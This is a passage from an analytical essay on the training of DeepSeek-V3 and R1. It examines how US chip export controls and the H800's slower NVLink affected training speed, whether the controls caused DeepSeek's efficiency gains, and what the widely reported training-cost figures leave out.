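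Nvidia's engineers found that reserving 20 SMs for DeepEP on H100s made matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient. These multiplications account for under half of V3's running time, so the overall loss is roughly a tenth. That is worthwhile if it helps to hide traffic that would otherwise take 30–40% of the running time, but the loss is still substantial, and DeepSeek has asked chipmakers to build separate hardware to handle the traffic.

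In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DeepEP reached more than 40 GB/s per chip, most of the 50 GB/s (400 gigabits a second) that an InfiniBand card can carry. They present the eight cards in each server as compensation for the weaker NVLink. But Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, the DGX H100, also has one card of that speed per chip, so DeepSeek had about the same network between servers as a buyer of unrestricted chips.

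DeepSeek's wiring saved money but did not make training noticeably faster. It gave each of the eight cards in a server its own network, which needs only two layers of switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for an ordinary three-layer network. When they rewired the cluster in a more conventional way, V3 trained at practically the same speed.

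### The four-server rule

The remaining measure changed the model itself. DeepSeek used node-limited routing, which sends each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. The router adds the two highest expert scores in each server, picks the four servers with the highest totals, and then chooses the eight highest-scoring experts within them.

The rule saves time because a token has to cross InfiniBand only once for each server it visits. After it arrives, NVLink passes it on to the other chips in that server. The saving can be worked out for 4,096 tokens, the length of one training sequence:

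- 4,096 tokens × 7,168 one-byte numbers = 29.4 MB
- 29.4 MB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.59 ms for each destination server
- eight servers: 8 × 0.59 = 4.7 ms
- four servers: 4 × 0.59 = 2.3 ms

At the more realistic speed of 40 GB/s, the times are 5.9 and 2.9 ms. The true times are a little lower because some experts are on the server that already holds the token.

The four-server limit by itself usually cuts the time by less than half, because a token's eight experts would rarely be in eight different servers anyway. If the router picked experts at random, they would be in 5.3 servers on average, so sending one copy per server would already cut the time from 4.7 to 3.1 ms. The limit cuts that by roughly another quarter and also caps the traffic from any one token.

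### What the NVLink cut cost V3

The export rule left InfiniBand alone, so the question is whether passing tokens on over the slower NVLink held up V3's training. In the same example, NVLink has to deliver up to eight copies of each token, one for each expert:

- 8 × 29.4 MB = 235 MB
- H800: 235 MB ÷ 160 GB/s = 1.5 ms
- H100: 235 MB ÷ 360 GB/s = 0.65 ms

The NVLink transfer takes less time on either chip than the 2.3 ms that InfiniBand needs. DeepSeek's code runs the two transfers at the same time, so the slower InfiniBand transfer determines the total time. An H100's faster NVLink would have been idle for longer without reducing that total.

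DeepSeek's own figures lead to the same conclusion. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could serve an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding time, while V3 needs an average of only two if a token's eight experts are spread across four servers. The same network could have served 13 experts per token in the same communication time.

A different model design could have made better use of an H100. If DeepSeek had limited each token to two servers, InfiniBand transfers would have taken only 1.2 ms. NVLink transfers on the H800 would still have taken 1.5 ms, making NVLink the bottleneck, which the H100's faster NVLink would have avoided. But a tighter limit gives the router fewer experts to choose from, which might have made the model worse.

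Nvidia's engineers measured the same imbalance on H100s with full-speed NVLink. Using Nvidia's own communication code, they sent 4,096 tokens to 256 experts, which took 0.66 ms when the experts were all in one server and 4.6 ms when they were spread over eight. If NVLink were as slow as the H800's, the time within one server would rise to at most 1.5 ms, about a third of the time across eight servers.

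In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo, Lin and colleagues at Huawei describe this as a general weakness of AI clusters. They write that tensor and expert parallelism are hard to extend across servers, so many operators keep them within a single server. Huawei has an interest in saying this because it sells a system with uniformly fast links, but Nvidia's measurements support the point.

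Most of DeepSeek's measures therefore deal with limits that H100 clusters share:

| DeepSeek's measure | Main limit it addressed | Position on H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tensor parallelism | NVLink speed | Nvidia used two-way, outside the experts |
| 16 pipeline stages, experts over 64 chips | Memory | Nvidia used 8 stages and 64 chips |
| DualPipe | InfiniBand speed and pipeline bubble | Nvidia used a similar overlap |
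| FP8 | Arithmetic speed, memory and InfiniBand speed | Nvidia also used FP8 |
| 20 SMs for communication | Moving data across both networks | Nvidia used the same code and number |
| Eight InfiniBand cards per server | InfiniBand speed | Standard in the DGX H100 |
| At most four servers per token | InfiniBand speed | Same InfiniBand speed |

Avoiding tensor parallelism is the only measure that clearly follows from the export rule. It is less clear whether the controls pushed DeepSeek to develop the others, since a company can have reasons to save computing time on any chip.

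### Estimates of the penalty

The first public estimates came from a Reuters report in May 2023, two months after Nvidia announced the H800. In the version carried by The Japan Times (2023), industry experts forecast that the chip would take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some unspecified AI tasks, and said it could double some costs. The 12% to 22% calculated above for dense models with eight-way tensor parallelism falls within that range, so the forecast is plausible for such models. It is of little use for judging a model like V3, which doesn't need tensor parallelism.

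Chinese buyers seem to have found the H800 good enough. Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023), a summary of the same report, cites an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that H800s would cut the training time of its largest AI system from 11 days to four. It also quotes Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, who said that some Chinese AI companies considered the controls "relatively small and manageable". Tencent's estimate compares the H800 with the company's previous equipment, so it shows a large improvement for Tencent but doesn't measure the gap between the H800 and the H100.

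No clean comparison of the H800 and H100 exists for a model like V3, since it would require training the same model with the same software on a cluster of each. In the closest published figures, DeepSeek's H800s ran 9% faster than Nvidia's H100s, which can only reflect differences in software, settings or measurement. Such differences can be far larger than any effect of NVLink. In a post about training V3 on its newer GB300 system, Nvidia reports that software changes alone made one training program about six times faster and another nearly ten times faster. Comparisons between Chinese and American systems for serving users have the same problem. Zuo and colleagues cite results for V3's sister model R1 on both chips, but with different software for each.

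A rough upper limit is still possible. On Nvidia's H100s, expert traffic that the software failed to hide took less than 5% of each step. If all of that time was spent waiting for NVLink, slowing NVLink to the H800's speed would raise it to about 11% and make the step 6% longer. This overstates the effect, because much of the waiting was probably for InfiniBand. Adding 2% for the lost option of tensor parallelism puts V3's slowdown between zero and about 8%. At the top of that range, H100s would have saved DeepSeek about four days out of 54.

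The range doesn't include the engineers' time. DeepSeek had to write and tune its own communication code, and nobody has published how long that took or how much of that time an H100 cluster would have saved. Measured by computing time alone, the H800 was almost as useful as an H100 for this model, which supports the argument that the 2022 rule set its threshold in the wrong place.

Links would have made a bigger difference if DeepSeek could have used Nvidia's next generation of hardware. In the GB200 system, NVLink connects 72 chips instead of eight, so tokens can reach experts on 64 chips without using InfiniBand. Nvidia's engineers trained V3 on GB200s at 4,020 tokens per second per chip, 2.8 times the speed of their H100s. Most of that gain comes from faster arithmetic, because a GB200 chip's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.5 times an H100's. Utilisation rose only from 37% to 42% of peak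 16-bit speed, and the GB200's larger memory may explain part of the rise.

The difference could be much larger when the model is answering users, because each chip then handles few tokens at a time and has less computation to do while data moves between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that InfiniBand at 50 GB/s would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for a single user, compared with about 1,200 on a system like the GB200. DeepSeek did not test these theoretical maximums. H100s with the same InfiniBand cards would face the same 67-token limit.

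## Deciding whether the controls caused the efficiency gains

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation". In its account, American companies had little reason to use chips sparingly because they could always add more, while Chinese engineers, who couldn't, looked for ways to train good models with less computing. It added that once China makes its own leading chips, the country will have the efficient methods as well. The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) likewise wrote that the restrictions had backfired.

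When an input becomes scarce, companies work harder at saving it, which economists call induced innovation. The controls could have made computing scarce for DeepSeek in two ways, by weakening each chip and by limiting how many it could buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supports the second explanation. In a July 2024 interview, which Gregory Allen quotes in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. *Inside DeepSeek-V3* (Tony, 2025) reports that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of another Chinese AI company, 01.AI, told the Wall Street Journal that 01.AI focused on efficient infrastructure because it didn't have many GPUs. The Diplomat (2025) suggests that without the controls, Chinese companies might simply have copied their American rivals' huge capital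 spending.

Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have developed without the controls. But if the controls caused its efficiency gains, DeepSeek should have developed its methods after the controls began, and those methods should conserve the resources the controls made scarce. Companies with plenty of chips should have lagged behind in efficiency, and V3 should have cost less to train than expected from the industry's usual progress.

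### When the techniques appeared

The best evidence from before the controls comes from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang co-founded and that owns DeepSeek. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s that High-Flyer built in 2021. The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, and Chinese companies could still buy it freely, including in Nvidia's DGX-A100 server, where NVLink joined all eight chips at 600 GB/s. High-Flyer chose cheaper PCIe cards and at first left out NVLink, to save money and keep the system stable. It gave each eight-chip server one InfiniBand card, while the DGX-A100 had nine.

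High-Flyer's engineers then wrote a program called HFReduce to make up for the slow links. It copied each chip's corrections to the model into the server's main memory, added them up there, and exchanged the totals with other servers while the chips went on calculating. HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's standard software on the same cluster. High-Flyer also split the network into two zones, which took 122 switches, compared with 200 for an ordinary three-layer network of similar size. An and colleagues reported that the resulting system had about 80% of the DGX-A100's performance for 60% of the cost.

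Before any export rule slowed its links, High-Flyer had chosen slow ones to save money and hidden much of the delay by overlapping communication with computation. DualPipe later applied the same idea to the traffic between experts. An and colleagues, who work for DeepSeek, wrote three years after the cluster was built and didn't date each piece of software, but the choice of hardware clearly came before the controls. High-Flyer added NVLink between pairs of chips once it began training large language models, so it was willing to pay for faster links when it needed them.

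The methods most closely associated with V3 appeared after the October 2022 rule. DeepSeek published its design for small, specialised experts in January 2024 and its memory-saving form of attention in May 2024, with V2, the model before V3. It published its 8-bit training method and DualPipe that December. This order fits the induced-innovation argument, but Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, so anything the company invented would have come after the rule anyway.

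The ideas DeepSeek built on are more informative, and several came from companies with unrestricted chips. Google had published large mixture-of-experts language models by 2021. In 2023, Microsoft researchers proposed 8-bit training for language models and reported that it used 39% less memory and ran 75% faster than 16-bit training. In 2024, Meta proposed multi-token prediction, which V3 also uses.

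The H800 also stayed on sale in China until October 2023. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presented the new expert design only about three months later, along with a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek probably did much of that work while it could still legally buy H800s, although it may have expected tighter rules.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may stem from the large A100 cluster it had before the controls, rather than from a scarcity of chips. This is plausible because finding efficient methods takes many experiments, which require chips to run.

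### What each technique saves

For training, the H800's only real defect was its slower NVLink, so a technique that responds to that defect should reduce NVLink traffic. Fine-grained experts, which Dai and colleagues introduced, increase it. The design splits each expert into several smaller ones and sends each token to proportionally more of them, which leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged. With 16 experts, a router that picks two has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router picks eight, it has about 4.4 billion, so the experts can specialise more, but each token has up to four times as many destinations. A company mainly worried about slow links would be unlikely to have started with this design.

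Dai and colleagues say they wanted to make the experts more specialised and reduce computation. In their tests, a model with 2 billion parameters matched an older design with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. Their 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA2 7B while using about 40% of the computation.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, mainly saves memory when the model is answering users. To produce each new token, the model compares it with all the earlier ones. Software therefore stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. In long conversations, these lists take up a lot of memory, and reading them takes more time than the arithmetic.

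Latent attention keeps one short list from which the model can rebuild the keys and values of all 128 attention heads. For V3, the saving per token is:

- ordinary attention: 61 layers × 128 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 4.0 MB
- latent attention: 61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 70 KB

Other companies had already shrunk the key-value cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B, which does this, needs 516 KB per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 66 GB in Llama, compared with 9 GB in V3. V3's smaller cache is valuable on any chip and has little to do with NVLink.

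Multi-token prediction also helps mainly with serving. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict both the next token and the one after it, so the model can propose two tokens at a time and check them together. Zhao and colleagues report that the extra prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time and lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

| What it mainly saves | Technique | DeepSeek's publication | Makes up for slower NVLink? |
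| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVLink traffic | Training without tensor parallelism | December 2024 | Yes |
| InfiniBand traffic and waiting | Four-server limit, DualPipe | December 2024 | Hardly |
| Arithmetic | Fine-grained experts | January 2024 | No, they add traffic |
| Arithmetic, memory and InfiniBand traffic | FP8 training | December 2024 | Hardly |
| Memory when serving users | Latent attention | May 2024 | No |
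| Time when serving users | Multi-token prediction | December 2024 | No |

The four-server limit would have been at least as useful on an H100, although Zhao and colleagues present both it and DualPipe as adaptations to the H800. The limit helps because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand, and on an H100 NVLink is nine times as fast as an InfiniBand card, compared with four times on an H800.

This mostly rules out the weaker links as the cause, but not the shortage of chips. A company that can't buy enough chips should try to save arithmetic and memory, as DeepSeek did, but so should a company that finds chips expensive. Zhao and colleagues give cost as a motive, writing that the price of huge clusters shuts out smaller teams and naming the French company Mistral alongside DeepSeek. This motive is hard to reconcile with Liang's remark about money, unless DeepSeek could afford many more chips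 than it could get but still far fewer than Meta.

### Use by companies with unrestricted chips

Companies with plenty of chips have also used DeepSeek's methods, which suggests the methods are worthwhile even without the controls. Nvidia's engineers have used 8-bit training, overlapped communication and DeepSeek's own communication code on H100s. According to CSIS, American companies were already adapting DeepSeek's techniques in early 2025, and some had discovered a few of them earlier without publishing. CSIS names neither the companies nor the techniques, so outsiders can't check the claim about earlier discovery. If this claim is true, it is strong evidence that chip scarcity wasn't necessary for developing such techniques.

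Google was using mixture of experts before the controls, which suggests that the controls weren't needed to produce this kind of efficiency gain. Tony gives the example of GLaM, which had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only about 97 billion for each token. Training it took about a third of the energy needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3. Other companies' adoption of DeepSeek's methods is weaker evidence, because Brookings could reply that scarcity made DeepSeek find the methods first and that everyone else then copied them because they save money anywhere.

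Latent attention is a better example for the scarcity argument. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese-language article on American analysts' visit to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, reports that the technique spread through China's AI industry within a year. But DeepSeek had published it openly, which may explain the rapid spread as much as a shortage of chips does.

### V3 and the usual rate of progress

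CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms and model designs cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. V3 looks far ahead of that trend when compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. Tony puts Llama's training at 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times V3's 2.788 million. At a threefold annual rate, an elevenfold gain should take 2.2 years.

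Most of the gap comes from Meta's choice of a dense model. V3 needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama. Everything else, including differences in the amount of text and in the chips' working speed, accounts for a factor of about 1.1. Llama is a poor baseline for the trend because mixture of experts could already have saved much of that arithmetic in 2021.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and called V3 an "expected point" on an existing curve of falling costs. He said Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and estimated that training costs usually fall about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind Sonnet in training compute. On those assumptions, a model as good as V3 should cost about an eighth as much to train as Sonnet had roughly a year earlier.

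V3's reported $5.6 million is about a quarter of Sonnet's cost if Sonnet cost $20 million, and about a ninth if it cost $50 million, so V3 is roughly on Amodei's trend. At Epoch AI's threefold rate, the expected saving would be sixfold, and V3 would be somewhat ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $34 million. Amodei's argument is informed, but he gave no exact cost for Sonnet, and he has an interest in the conclusion because he supports export controls and runs a competing company.

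Amodei also explained why American efficiency gains are easy to miss. In a passage quoted by CSIS, he wrote that companies spend the savings on training smarter models. A laboratory can therefore become much more efficient without releasing a cheap model. This weakens Brookings' inference that heavy American spending on chips means companies are under little pressure to use them well.

DeepSeek quickly became more efficient at using the same type of chip. Tony reports an estimate that it used H800s about 60% more efficiently for V3 than for V2, roughly six months earlier. That estimate counts only active parameters and leaves out attention. With attention included, V2 needed 155 billion FLOP per token. Training took 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so each chip averaged 249 trillion FLOP per second. That is 25% of the chip's 16-bit peak, compared with 39% for V3.

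The improvement is 55% by this count. A shortage of chips could explain this part of V3's efficiency most easily, because DeepSeek was getting more work out of a chip it could no longer legally import. But V2's utilisation was low to begin with, and V3's is close to the 37% that Nvidia's engineers later reached on H100s.

### Allen's objection and the reply

Allen rejects the claim that the controls caused the efficiency gains, for three reasons. First, every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency and had a large financial incentive to do so, and High-Flyer was pursuing it before the controls existed. Second, Allen argues that the claim ignores how far China might have got with unrestricted chips. Third, chips were in short supply worldwide, so those that Nvidia couldn't sell to China went mostly to American customers.

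Only the first reason is about the cause of DeepSeek's efficiency. It shows that the controls didn't create the incentive to be efficient, but they could still have strengthened it. Drivers already have a reason to save fuel, for example, but they drive less when its price doubles.

Scarcity can also change which efficiencies a company looks for. Allen accepts this, writing that Chinese companies put efficiency first, especially methods suited to the H800's limits, because that was their most attractive research direction. CSIS also notes that High-Flyer had concentrated more on latency (the delay before a computer responds), which matters to a trading firm. DeepSeek needed to finish as much training as possible on a fixed number of chips. Its research priorities therefore probably changed somewhat, but the move from trading to language models would have caused much of that change anyway.

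### Studies of Chinese AI research

A company's history can't settle whether the controls caused the efficiency gains, but a shift across many Chinese researchers would be good evidence. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift in two datasets.

They first counted how often developers copied, or "forked", projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the export controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the rule changes of December 2024. They compared language-model projects with other projects, and Chinese developers with American ones. Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group, a difference of 0.131.

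Jin and colleagues inferred developers' locations from the time of day, assigning all activity in hours 0 to 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If these are UTC hours, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes activity from the European working day and the New York morning. The five weeks after the December 2024 event also include the release of V3, which could have increased forks by itself. Forks are copies of existing software, so an increase shows interest in that software but doesn't show that developers created new efficient methods.

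Their second measure addresses the question more directly. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms about saving computing resources, such as "quantization", "memory footprint" and "training cost". They tracked how many more such papers China produced than the United States, relative to a starting quarter. After the October 2022 rule, China's relative output rose in fine-tuning with few parameters, faster serving, model compression and AI on small devices. They don't list training efficiency, the field most relevant to V3's low training cost, in their summary of the results.

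This measure uses the number of efficiency papers instead of their share of each country's total, and China's total AI output was growing much faster than America's. Suppose both countries devote 10% of their papers to efficiency. If China's total goes from 1,000 to 2,000 while America's goes from 1,000 to 1,200, China's lead in efficiency papers rises from zero to 80, although neither country's share has changed. Jin and colleagues also date the starting quarter to 2022 in one place and 2020 in another. They describe their results as associations, and these are too weak to show that the controls changed what Chinese researchers worked on.

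Huxiu makes a broader claim, that Chinese companies get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of computing as standard scaling formulas predict. It compares them with Toyota, which developed cheaper production methods when resources were scarce. Chinese models are only six to eight months behind American ones despite a much larger gap in computing, and the estimate attributes the unexplained difference to efficiency. But the difference could also come from undercounted chips, published American research or training on the outputs of American models.

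A month before V3 appeared, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) described in *Whack-a-Chip* how the Chinese company Tencent ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule. They see this as an example of efficiency gains across machine learning as a whole, which had weakened the controls. If so, the gains made the controls less effective, but the controls need not have caused them.

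### Nvidia's technical help

The scarcity argument is that the efficiency gains came from Chinese engineers working under pressure. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), gave Nvidia some of the credit in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026. Citing Nvidia's internal records, he wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains" and had made near-frontier performance possible on H800s (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

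The letter quotes two phrases from those records. One attributes the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other gives V3's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, where DeepSeek describes its own work, so Nvidia's staff may simply have passed on DeepSeek's published claims. The quotations don't identify any technique that Nvidia contributed, and the letter says that Nvidia saw DeepSeek as a customer entitled to "standard technical support".

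Nvidia's public statement doesn't settle the matter. Nvidia said that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military and that depending on American technology would make no sense, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters report in The Standard. It did not address the technical help. DeepSeek did not respond to a Reuters request sent outside business hours in China.

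Nvidia probably gave DeepSeek some help with V3, because chipmakers routinely support large customers. An and colleagues write that they consulted engineers from AMD and Nvidia about slow communication on the A100 cluster. The engineers helped trace the problem to a feature missing from AMD's processors, and DeepSeek's own HFReduce program worked around it. If Nvidia did more than this for V3, part of the efficiency gain came from an American supplier that wanted its product for the Chinese market to perform well.

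### How much of the gain to credit to the controls

The methods that compensate for the H800's slower NVLink add nothing to V3's lead over American models, because at best they make an H800 as fast as an H100. Any real gain from the controls must have come from the shortage of chips.

Even if the controls caused all of DeepSeek's own improvements in expert design and chip use, they would account for a factor of only about 2.3 in the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours between V3 and Llama. In small-scale tests by Dai and colleagues, the expert design improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.5, which may not hold for a model as large as V3. Better use of the chips between V2 and V3 contributed another factor of 1.55. Without either improvement, V3 would have needed about 6.5 million GPU-hours, still only about a fifth of Llama's total. The controls' true effect is probably well below a factor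 of 2.3, since High-Flyer was already doing this kind of engineering in 2021 and any company that pays for chips has a reason to continue it.

There is little sign that the controls also made DeepSeek choose mixture of experts over dense models. If they did, the estimate would be much higher. By January 2024 DeepSeek had trained both kinds, including a dense model with 67 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues justified using mixture of experts on the grounds that it requires less computation, and Google had used it partly for the same reason before the controls began.

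## Separating the cost of one run from the cost of the model

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is a calculated price, not a sum that it paid. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies the run's GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

- pre-training: 2,664,000 × $2 = $5.328 million
- training on longer texts: 119,000 × $2 = $238,000
- final tuning: 5,000 × $2 = $10,000
- total: $5.576 million

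DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out, but $2 per GPU-hour is still a reasonable price. Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 when they price training runs in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. That range would put V3's run between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The hourly price matters far less than the costs that the GPU-hours leave out.

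### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research on the model's design, training methods and data. This research includes "ablation" experiments, which remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The total also excludes salaries, the cost of collecting and cleaning the text, and the chips that run the model for users after release.

The reported figure includes only part of the chips' purchase price. A rental price normally covers the owner's hardware and electricity, spread over several years, and V3's run used the chips for less than two months. At $30,000 each, a typical market price for an H100 at the time, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, or 11 times the reported figure. DeepSeek needed that money before it could start, but it could use the same chips for other models afterwards.

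The $10,000 for final tuning is especially incomplete. It covers the 5,000 GPU-hours spent tuning V3. During this stage, DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of a model from its R1 series, but it lists no cost for developing that model.

### From rental price to headline

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took the cost as a sign that developers could now train a frontier-class model for roughly that amount. That is fair if "train" means the final run alone. By late January 2025, headlines had reduced the claim to a $6 million model. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, called this wrong and compared it to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its history at well above $500 million.

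Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had already objected in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert considered the GPU-hours useful for judging how efficiently DeepSeek trained the model, but called it "deceptive" to treat the cost of renting chips for the final run as the cost of the model. Laboratories usually test ideas in thousands of small runs before they risk a large one. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the method for one release, Tülu 3. Lambert guessed that V3's pre-training experiments used two to four times as much computing as the reported run.

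Lambert also estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost about $500 million, including chips, electricity and a large technical team (the V3 paper lists 139 names). That total covers everything the company did that year. The estimate is loose because Lambert did not know whether DeepSeek owned its chips or what its staff cost in China. In a later note, Lambert added that DeepSeek had stated the exclusions openly and that the criticism was mostly of the public reaction.

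### Comparing final runs with final runs

Meta's figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B is the most comparable to DeepSeek's, because both cover the training of one released model. At $2 an hour, Meta's GPU-hours would cost $61.7 million, compared with $5.6 million for V3.

V3's sparse design, which needs only about a tenth of Llama's arithmetic per token, accounts for roughly $49 million of the $56 million gap. If V3 had needed as much arithmetic per token as Llama, training it on the same chips at the same speed would have taken about 27 million GPU-hours, or $55 million. DeepSeek's engineers also got somewhat more work out of each chip than Meta's did, but this saved much less. Epoch AI thought V3's run looked expensive for the amount of arithmetic involved, given how little of the chips' peak speed DeepSeek used.

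In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would be roughly four to nine times the cost of V3's run. He accepted DeepSeek's number for this comparison and distinguished it from the much higher cost of research and development. He rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Those billions are company budgets, which also pay for research, failed runs and serving users.

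The opposite mistake is to compare DeepSeek's total spending with the cost of one American run. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories, but he relied on a reported chip fleet that he could not confirm. The difference looks large when DeepSeek is compared with OpenAI. Lambert's figure of $500 million for a full year of DeepSeek's spending is a tenth of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and training compute alone in 2024.

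### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave a cost for R1, its reasoning model, in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper. The company started from V3's base model, the version that had finished pre-training but not the final tuning. It first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for correct answers. It then trained R1 itself, partly on examples that came out of this work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the chips and hours for both, again at $2 an hour:

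- R1-Zero: 512 H800s × 198 hours = 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000
- creating examples for fine-tuning: 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000
- R1: 512 H800s × 80 hours = 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000
- total: 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000

This total leaves out the cost of training V3, the model on which R1 was built. It also leaves out DeepSeek's trial runs on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, and there is no entry for the unsuccessful attempts that the paper describes.

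ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* nevertheless presented the $294,000 as the price of "an industry-leading model". CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported it alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about training the base model, which R1's figure excludes. $100 million is 340 times R1's figure, but only 17 times the combined figure for R1 and its base model. Even the second ratio compares a rental price with a number that Altman did not break down. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* avoided the mistake by adding the roughly $6 million for the base model.

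| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, starting from V3's base model | 0.147 million | $0.29 million |
| V3 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| R1, including V3's base model | 2.93 million | $5.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | $61.7 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not published | A few tens of millions, according to Amodei |

### How much computing goes into experiments

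DeepSeek has not published its experimental computing, so outsiders have to borrow a ratio from other companies. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and training compute at three of them:

| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
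| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI estimate is the least certain. Epoch AI took the total from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. It then estimated the final runs from outside the company. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

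Z.ai and MiniMax are better guides to DeepSeek because they are Chinese companies with much smaller budgets, and they disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs. The share of MiniMax's compute spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model. Without that model the share falls to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind the model.

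DeepSeek could have spent a larger share of its spending on final runs than OpenAI did, because a company that follows others can skip experiments whose results it already knows. MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Purely as an illustration, suppose that V3's final run was 10% to 20% of the computing in its whole development programme:

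- at 20%: 2.788 million ÷ 0.20 = 13.9 million GPU-hours, or about 1,600 chips running for a year
- at 10%: 2.788 million ÷ 0.10 = 27.9 million GPU-hours, or about 3,200 chips running for a year

At $2 per GPU-hour, the programme would have cost $28 million to $56 million. Lambert guesses that experiments used two to four times as many GPU-hours as the final run, which implies a smaller total of about 8 to 14 million GPU-hours, with the final run making up 20% to 33% of it.

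The ratios measure spending, so they are better suited to estimating GPU-hours than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, between jobs or after a failed one, so experiments would account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. The choice of which work to count as part of the programme is also arbitrary. DeepSeek's work on expert design served both V2 and V3, and there is no correct way to divide its cost between them.

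The cluster that trained V3 could supply 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year, which falls within the illustrative range. Experiments for V3 alone therefore don't imply that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of other chips. Estimates of a fleet that large have to be based on other evidence or on other uses for the chips.

### Distillation

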